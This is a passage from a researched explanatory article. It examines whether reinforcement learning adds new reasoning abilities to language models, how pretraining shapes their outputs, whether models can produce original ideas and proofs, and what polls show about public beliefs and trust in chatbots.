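Clay and colleagues gave rewards at random, and their results are further evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved at mathematics when it was trained only on mathematics prompts. Its most frequent answers received the most rewards by chance, and many of them were correct. The same training reduced the accuracy of another model, OLMo 3, on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%.

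### Does pass@k measure ability?

One objection is that a model can eventually guess a short answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore argues that high scores at large k can reflect the number of attempts instead of reasoning. It proposes counting only problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. In the example with two problems, a required share of 50% would give the base model a score of zero and the trained model 50%.

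Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of guessing, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

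The two measures suit different uses. Pass@100 matters to someone who can check answers automatically, because they can ask for 100 programs and keep the one that works. One right answer among 99 wrong ones is almost useless to someone who can't check them.

The base model's advantage at large k is not universal either. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found it on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model, but a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested. On Zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to match people with houses and other attributes, trained models of both sizes solved problems that their base models did not solve even at large k. Such puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining data than mathematics and code, which would leave more for reinforcement learning to add.

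Longer training might also change the result. In one run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They left open whether a model trained on a much larger scale could overtake the base model.

### Problems the base model doesn't solve

By 2026, researchers were asking when reinforcement learning adds a new ability and when it only makes an existing one more reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that this depends on whether the base model sometimes produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out the individual steps.

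| Base model's starting point | Expected effect of rewarding correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sometimes solves the whole problem | Makes success more reliable, with little gain at large k |
| Can do each step but rarely combines them | Can teach the combination if some attempts earn a reward |
| Can't do some of the steps | Little or no progress without other training first |

Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues that fits the middle row. They taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings.

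In Qu's own tests on three small models, some models could carry out every step reliably but never produced a complete solution during reinforcement learning, so they failed to improve. After a modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps, they began to succeed, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains.

Proving that a base model can never solve a problem is hard, because a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts still has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Qu therefore asks whether the model is likely enough to succeed within a feasible number of attempts, rather than whether its chance of success is exactly zero.

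Partial credit can provide a signal before the first complete success. Clay and colleagues tested this on an AIME problem from 2025, which asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The equation factors as (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, so at least one bracket must be zero. The first bracket is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. This counts x = y = 0 twice, so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, while training that also rewarded intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Some of the model's solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

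This experiment is better evidence that reward design matters than that reinforcement learning can create an ability from nothing. Clay and colleagues present it as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model can already do. But a model with a 3.9% success rate has a pass@100 of about 98%, so by that measure it could already solve the problem. After the researchers trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit, although it relearned some of the steps.

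Agents may gain more from reinforcement learning because they act over several rounds and receive new information between them. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that in one category of tasks, the trained and base models scored similarly on a single attempt (33% and 36%). With 64 attempts, the trained model was ahead because it could solve a few additional problems. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics.

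### A few different choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined which tokens account for the improvement. Reinforcement learning had raised the average success rate of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write solutions, but inserted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's average success rate to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

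The trained model usually began its solutions with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. When the researchers used the same opening but inserted the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, the score was 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore depended on the trained model's particular choices of token. On the problem about pairs of integers, for example, the base model overlooked the overlap between the two groups of solutions, while the trained model checked for it.

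The result partly supports Yue and colleagues, since the base model could write nearly all of a successful solution itself. But the change isn't trivial, because each inserted token affects everything the base model writes after it, so a few tokens can decide whether a solution succeeds. The average solution also became almost twice as long.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning changed the base model's preferred tokens at far fewer positions than imitation did.

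### The influence of pretraining after reinforcement learning

Some developers build a link to the earlier model into the objective. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's probabilities before reinforcement learning, which helps to keep its language fluent. Clay and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

average reward/c − Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier model

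where a smaller constant c gives the reward more weight. The best possible result multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by e raised to the power r/c, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With c = 0.2, a correct answer gains a factor of about 148 over a wrong one, so a success rate of 1% becomes 60%. If one correct solution was three times as likely as another, it stays three times as likely. A solution with a probability of zero stays at zero.

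Yue and colleagues left out this penalty when they compared training algorithms, and the base models still had the advantage at large k. The penalty therefore can't be the only reason a trained model resembles its base model. The trained model also starts from the base model's weights and learns from answers that those weights make likely.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested whether training on next-token prediction affects how models perform on tasks where probability should make no difference. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) In one task, GPT-4 had to decode sentences in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet, so each had exactly one correct solution. GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the solution was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

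GPT-4's decoding mistakes often made the text more ordinary. When the correct solution was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own". The input ruled out this answer, because "owl" is "bjy" in the code and "own" is "bja". But a model that decodes imperfectly combines evidence from the letters with its expectations about the text. If the letters favour "owl" by 10 to 1 and the context favours "own" by 10,000 to 1, "own" wins by 1,000 to 1. The more reliably a model decodes the letters, the less the context influences its answer.

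Common tasks were also easier than equally simple rare ones. For example, ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common on the web as ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

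McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The table shows accuracy on the cipher with a shift of 13.

| Model | Least probable solutions | Most probable solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13% | 51% |
| o1 | 47% | 92% |

The reasoning model, o1, was much better overall, but the performance gap between probable and improbable solutions didn't shrink. Task rarity had a weaker effect. For example, o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. With harder examples, it again did better on common tasks than on rare ones.

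These figures don't show how large the effect is in the much stronger models of late 2026, but newer experiments confirm that pretraining affects what reinforcement learning achieves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on written reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted final performance well. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster, and a language model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern. This agrees with *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), in which general language models stayed far below expert level despite being rewarded for good chess moves. The study found evidence that they had learned too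 little about chess beforehand.

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step, and even this habit can come from training text. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced the word through the training of OLMo 3. It appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining, but about four times per 1,000 after a later stage whose data included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning made the habit more frequent in several models that already had it. Qwen2.5-7B didn't have the habit, and didn't develop it when researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to it.

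### When "next-token predictor" is accurate

A reasoning model of this type still outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a program still picks one. The term "next-token predictor" therefore still accurately describes its output format after any amount of reinforcement learning.

"Next-token prediction" describes the objective of pretraining and of the later imitation of chosen answers, because in both stages a text supplies the correct next token. If a base model gives "Alright" a probability of 10% at the start of a solution, we could compare that number with how often solutions in similar texts begin that way. Reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to match that frequency. It makes "Alright" more likely if solutions that begin with it receive more reward, however rarely people start that way. Current models have usually been through both kinds of training, so "next-token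 prediction" describes only part of their objective.

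## Research proposals and mathematical proofs: new ideas

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that already exists, and many people conclude that it can only recombine or average that text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists the slogan "the average of the internet" as a common misunderstanding. The research survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) also takes a version of this view, arguing that next-token training favours small extensions of existing knowledge over the bold leaps that scientific discovery often requires.

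### Probabilities for texts nobody has written

A language model learns a distribution over texts rather than an average text. If half the poems with a certain title rhyme and half don't, the best predictor gives each kind half the probability. Sampling then produces either a rhymed poem or an unrhymed one, never a half-rhymed one. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a particular product draws from it.

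A standard model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so its distribution also covers texts that nobody has written. A program that picked tokens uniformly at random could produce any text as well, but with GPT-2's vocabulary, its chance of producing a particular 100-token proof would be about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. A model can help with new ideas only if it gives good new texts a far higher probability than that, which requires patterns that apply beyond its training texts.

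### Predicting people can be harder than imitating them

Another version of the inference is that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes.

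Suppose a text contains the line "8,633, 89, 97". Its author could have picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model processes the product first, so it has to find the factors to predict the rest reliably. If it assigns equal probability to each of the 25 primes below 100, its loss on the first factor is 3.22 nats. A model that can factor the number and puts the smaller prime first has a loss of zero. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two large enough primes on an ordinary computer, though multiplying them is easy.

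A language model trained on scientific papers has to predict their results sections, which report experimental outcomes that the researchers themselves may not have been able to predict. It also has to predict the mistakes people make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person so well that she can guess which errors the person will make and act them out, without necessarily being as error-prone herself.

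Yudkowsky concluded that the models' training task is harder than being a human. A commenter on the post objected that the two tasks can't be compared this way, because human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that imitation can't produce abilities the imitated people lack.

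The narrower claim holds, because the loss keeps falling as a model gets better at such predictions, even beyond human ability. But another commenter pointed out that the argument about primes doesn't show that a real network can get that good. Sutskever's example of the detective novel has the same limitation.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can outperform the people it learned from at chess. The researchers trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the text of human games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated at most 1000, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500. None received the rules or a picture of the board.

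The researchers then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. When the models nearly always picked the most likely continuation, those trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 would expect to score about 95% against one rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

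Averaging explains the improvement. Suppose five players reach the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favourite mistake, which is different for each player. A model that has learned from all five equally gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 12%. The result depends on decoding:

| Decoding | All five make different mistakes | All five make the same mistake |
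|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

The figures show how often the model plays the best move. At temperature 1, it is exactly as good as the average player. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds generally when all the players contribute equally in every position, so a perfect predictor that samples from its own probabilities can't beat the best of them. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a vote among the players, which removes individual mistakes but makes shared ones more common.

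Most of the benefit in the experiment came from a small share of positions. This fits the explanation, since a weak player may play reasonably until one blunder decides the game. The researchers suggest that the third model didn't improve because its training data were less varied. In common positions, the moves in its training games differed less than those in weaker players' games, so there was less for a vote to correct.

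In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two other ways a model can surpass its sources. It can rely on each expert where that expert is strong, provided that people write more about what they know. It can also combine facts when no single expert knew all of them. For example, if one author writes that a company has its headquarters in a certain town, and another writes that the town is in a certain country, the model can infer which country the company is based in.

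Researchers trained GPT-2 on texts by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding.

These results refute the claim that imitation limits a model to the level of its best source, but they don't show that a model can have an idea whose parts nobody knew before. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

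### Blind reviews of research proposals

Research proposals are a more direct test of new ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Of these, 49 wrote a proposal, 79 reviewed proposals without knowing where they came from, and 24 did both. All the proposals concerned new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as factual accuracy and computer code.

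For each human proposal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. The model first searched for related papers, then wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic and ranked them by repeatedly comparing pairs. For a third group of proposals, one of the researchers chose the best of the model's ideas by hand. All the proposals were then rewritten in a uniform style. In a small test, experts could not tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart.

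The reviewers gave these average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Human | AI, ranked by the model | AI, chosen by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant in three analyses, while the difference in feasibility was not. But the human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When half of the reviewers were used to separate the best quarter of ideas from the worst, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

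Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct by an automatic measure of similarity, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas with an instruction to avoid them. The share of new ideas kept falling as the model generated more. The model can write individual proposals that experts consider novel, but the number of distinct ideas doesn't grow in proportion to the number it generates.

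### Carrying out the proposals

A proposal can sound new and still produce poor results when carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers therefore carried out proposals from the first study, 19 by people and 24 by the model. The organisers assigned the proposals at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on each project. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing whether a person or the model had proposed each idea.

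| Measure | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI proposals than for the human ones on all four measures. The human proposals then scored higher on each measure, but with only 43 projects, these differences were not significant when each project counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals, and weaker evidence that the human ones were better.

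One reason is that reviewers often assume a proposed method will work. Once they saw results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The model had also proposed some studies with human judges that were too expensive to run, so in six projects the researchers replaced the judges with automatic scoring. Leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusions.

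Both studies tested a model from 2024 on one narrow type of research, so the scores don't measure what the models of late 2026 can do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared ideas from newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those in 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, then gave a model those works' titles and abstracts and asked for a new idea.

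Another model sorted all the ideas by motivation and method. Connecting separate lines of research was the motivation for only 12% of the human ideas, compared with 47% to 64% for the nine models. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. Even for the closest model, more than a third of the ideas would need a different motivation to match the human distribution.

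This result seems to directly support the claim that models recombine existing ideas, but the task may have encouraged them to do so. The prompt contained a handful of papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them. The human researchers had worked from everything they knew, including their own failed experiments, and the comparison included only those of their ideas that had led to published papers. The study shows what models tend to propose in this setting, but it doesn't establish the limits of what they can propose.

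### A pun and a missing plan

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the training objective itself limits originality. It uses small artificial tasks in which a program can check whether an output is valid and whether it appeared in the training data.

One task imitates a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke connects shoes and spies through a word related to both. Its writer would naturally choose "sneakers" first, although the word comes last. In the task, each parent node has several children, and every training example lists two children followed by their shared parent. The model has to produce new examples of this kind.

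The easiest method is to choose a parent and then any two of its children. This requires learning only the links between parents and children, of which there are 5,000 if 100 parents have 50 children each. But next-token training shows the model both children before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. This is the same shortcut as in the star graph. The model then gets no training signal to choose the parent in advance, and has to learn which children can follow one another, about 250,000 pairs in all.

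Nagarajan and colleagues expected next-token training to need more data on this task rather than fail completely as it had on the star graph. They measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Teacherless training hides the answer's earlier tokens from the model. It raised the share of such outputs nearly fivefold for a model with 2 billion parameters, both on the pun task and on a task that required triangles of connected nodes. The models trained only on the next token failed mainly by repeating training examples.

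The other two tasks required lists of connections that could be rearranged into a single circle or line. Teacherless training also helped on these tasks, but much smaller transformers gained little or nothing from it. Diffusion models, which fill in all the tokens over several rounds, did better than next-token models of similar size on all four tasks.

The source of randomness also affected the results. The researchers put a meaningless random string before each training example, then gave the trained model new strings instead of relying on token sampling. Even with greedy decoding, the model produced varied and original outputs. This may be because a random choice at the start lets the model follow a single plan, whereas sampling makes it keep many possible plans open at every token. The researchers say they don't fully understand the effect.

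These tasks show that the objective can reduce originality when an output depends on a choice that the text reveals only at the end. It is less clear how much this affects research ideas. The researchers expect the gap to shrink with more data, and in a test on summaries of news articles, teacherless training increased variety only slightly and not in every case. They studied only training on examples, without reinforcement learning or written reasoning. A model that makes notes first could write down the choice, such as a joke's punchline, before it writes the output, though the researchers doubt that listing candidates this way is efficient when there are very many of them.

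Next-token training can also help a model find new connections. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on a large graph, and the networks placed related nodes close together even when no training example contained both. They suggest that this kind of memory could help a model connect facts scattered across its training data, which some types of creativity require. It could also make a model invent connections that don't exist.

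### The same metaphor from many models

Repetition would matter less if different models repeated different things. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. It used a separate model to turn every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical.

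In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

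Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this proves. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will score higher than that even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

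They also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 85.1% of those that gave only one metaphor. Other metaphors included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Neither study collected answers from people, so the results don't show how often a human writer would also choose a river.

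### Pretraining, post-training or decoding

The sameness could arise at any stage between the training data and the finished answer. Decoding is the easiest stage to test, because researchers can change it without retraining the model. Lin attributes bland output partly to low temperatures and greedy decoding. These settings reduce variety, but they can't explain the results of Jiang and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 1. They also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which excludes tokens far less likely than the most likely one, and 61.2% of the similarity scores were still above 0.8.

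Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the weights must contain alternatives that the usual prompt rarely brings out. Min-p sampling didn't help, but they argue that this doesn't show developers have to change the training, since min-p may simply be a poor way to increase variety.

Pretraining teaches a model to match the patterns in its training text. If 40% of written metaphors about time involve a river, the best predictor should produce one 40% of the time. Post-training can then increase that share. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model ideally multiplies each answer's relative probability by e^(r/c), where r is the answer's reward and c is the strength of the penalty. With c = 0.2, a reward only 0.36 higher for river metaphors multiplies their odds by about six, which raises their share from 40% to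 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mild preference among the people who rate answers could make a model's answers nearly uniform.

Other experiments make this plausible. Reinforcement learning reduced the range of mathematics problems that some models could solve when given many attempts, and it also weakened the match between a model's probabilities and how often its answers were correct. But neither result concerns metaphors, and Jiang and colleagues do not establish the causes. They suggest that different developers may use similar data or train on text written by other models. Researchers could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by giving the same requests to base models, their post-trained versions and people.

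### Search guided by an automatic checker

Similarity among a model's outputs is a serious problem for someone who wants a hundred different stories, but it matters less to someone who needs one correct solution and has an automatic checker. The checker can find a rare success among thousands of attempts without anyone reading the failures.

Lin describes several systems that work this way. FunSearch combines a pretrained language model with a program that scores its proposals, and it has discovered new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve also builds new proposals from the best results so far, so the search gradually moves away from what the model would write at first. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The model's weights can stay the same throughout, so the search adds something that a single answer from the model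 would lack.

Lin notes that this strategy is weaker where people disagree about what counts as success. Research proposals are an example. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best automatic judge agreed with the reviewers' ranking 53.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. Finding out whether a proposal worked took a researcher about 100 hours. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can test every step of a proof written in its formal language. It can't test whether the theorem is interesting, but mathematicians already agree that a famous open problem is.

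### The proofs of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) describes the release and the sign error behind the three withdrawals. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers have proof code that a computer can check.

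OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that day, with a version for Lean. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns so that the value of either determines the value of the other. For example, x might have to be two hours later than y on a clock. One can easily check whether all the rules can hold at once by choosing a value for one unknown, following the rules to the others, and trying another value if that fails.

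The conjecture is that, if the unknowns can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all, but perhaps not all, the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof has consequences for many practical problems. Suppose someone wants to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Researchers had already shown that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

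Memorisation can't explain the proof, because nobody had written one before. The vote that improved the chess models can't explain it either, because it relied on many weak players finding the right move some of the time, and no group of mathematicians had been finding correct proofs of the conjecture. The proof does use existing definitions and theorems, but so do human proofs. If that makes it recombination, then recombination isn't a limit that separates models from mathematicians. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof invents a completely new construction. If she is right, models can do more than apply known techniques to new cases.

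A system that includes a language model can therefore produce important new mathematics. The proof doesn't show which part of the model's training made this possible. Pretraining could have given the model knowledge of the field and even a very small chance of producing the central idea. Reinforcement learning could have made such ideas more likely, or taught the model to combine steps that it had rarely combined before. A long search while answering could also have contributed, since the model can try many approaches after a single prompt.

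Researchers could investigate this by giving the same problem to versions of the model from different stages of training, with equal computing time. If the base model failed, the result would still be ambiguous, because it might have succeeded with more attempts. They could also calculate how probable the base model finds each token of the finished proof, as Cooper and colleagues did with novels. Tokens with a very low probability would show where later training or search had changed the direction of the proof. Both tests require the weights from each stage, which outside researchers didn't have when OpenAI posted the proofs.

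## A poll on how chatbots work: what the public and the experts believe

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 adults in the United States about AI. One question asked what a chatbot such as ChatGPT does when someone gives it a prompt, and offered four answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of the published data, gives the results:

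| Answer | All adults | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | 44% |
| It guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% | 27% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | not given |
| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% | not given |

Only the answer about next words counted as correct. Regular users chose it no more often than everyone else, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people how it produces its answers.

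Respondents knew more about what chatbots do than about how they do it. While 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, only 39% said that AI learns to write from huge amounts of existing text. Another 33% thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is partly true, because developers use human-written answers in post-training. About half (51%) knew that "hallucination" means an AI has made something up, but 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind.

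### What one multiple-choice question can show

The poll's margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 28% who chose the correct answer are hard to distinguish from the 25% expected from blind guessing. Only 6% chose the hidden writer, so the answers as a whole don't look like blind guesses, but many people may have ruled out that answer and guessed among the other three. Up to 63% of respondents could have done this, which would account for 21 points of each of the three shares. In that case, only 7% would have chosen the next-word answer because they believed it. The four published shares add up to 100%, so they don't include anyone who said they didn't know.

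The wording could also have had the opposite effect. Someone who knows roughly how a language model works might reject the correct answer because "guessing" sounds too careless for a system that solves difficult mathematics problems. The respondents came from a web panel. Weighting can match the panel to the population by age or education, but it can't correct for every difference between people who join panels and people who don't. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, so the margin of error for users alone is nearly 6 points, and the one-point differences in the table are well within it.

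A more basic problem is that many chatbots do look things up, by searching the web before they answer. Search engines now write AI summaries too. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of American adults said they saw such summaries at least sometimes. Anyone who has seen a chatbot list the web pages it used has good reason to say it looks up answers.

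The false part of the database answer is "the exact answer". Even after a search, the model writes its own reply, which can differ from the documents found. Without a search, it relies on its weights, which don't store facts as separate entries, as the reversal curse shows. Reciting a memorised text is the closest it comes to an exact lookup, and this is possible for only a few books.

The answer that counted as correct is also incomplete, because it describes pretraining and the form of the output but leaves out reinforcement learning and search. A better poll would separate the model from the product, for example by asking what a chatbot does with web search switched off.

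### Trust in Britain

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults, which asked about trust in chatbots rather than how they work. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted information from chatbots about public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, compared with 38% for personal relationships. On most topics, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, and trusted social media and traditional news less.

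The survey matched the British population by age, gender and region, but not by experience with AI. Of the respondents, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos poll that Enock and Margetts cite. If people who use chatbots trust them more, the survey's figures overstate trust in the general population.

*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database may trust those answers too much, because they think the facts have been checked. This is plausible, but testing it would require asking the same people about both their beliefs and their trust. The British respondents trusted online search more than chatbots, so they don't simply treat chatbots as another kind of search engine.

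### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Trust in a model is a problem when it exceeds the model's accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between the two in experiments with 301 Americans. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 came from a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, while GPT-4o had short-answer trivia questions.

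Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Model | Confidence from the model's own probabilities | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
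| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were right, but the explanations didn't convey it to readers. Participants also had little relevant knowledge of their own. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

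A second experiment varied the explanations. Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's own probability. There, participants' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and participants were better at recognising right answers.

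These results come from old models and deliberately difficult questions, of which the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to easier questions would expect better answers, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to everyday use of the models of late 2026. The suggested remedy also depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that recent models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks, where a warning would be most useful, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

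People's beliefs about a chatbot also affect how they interpret its obvious mistakes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp and colleagues of people who received nonsensical replies. Those with a background in computer science or a lot of experience with language models treated the replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord, found this uncanny, and became more afraid of AI in general.

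### Does explaining the mechanism change people's minds?

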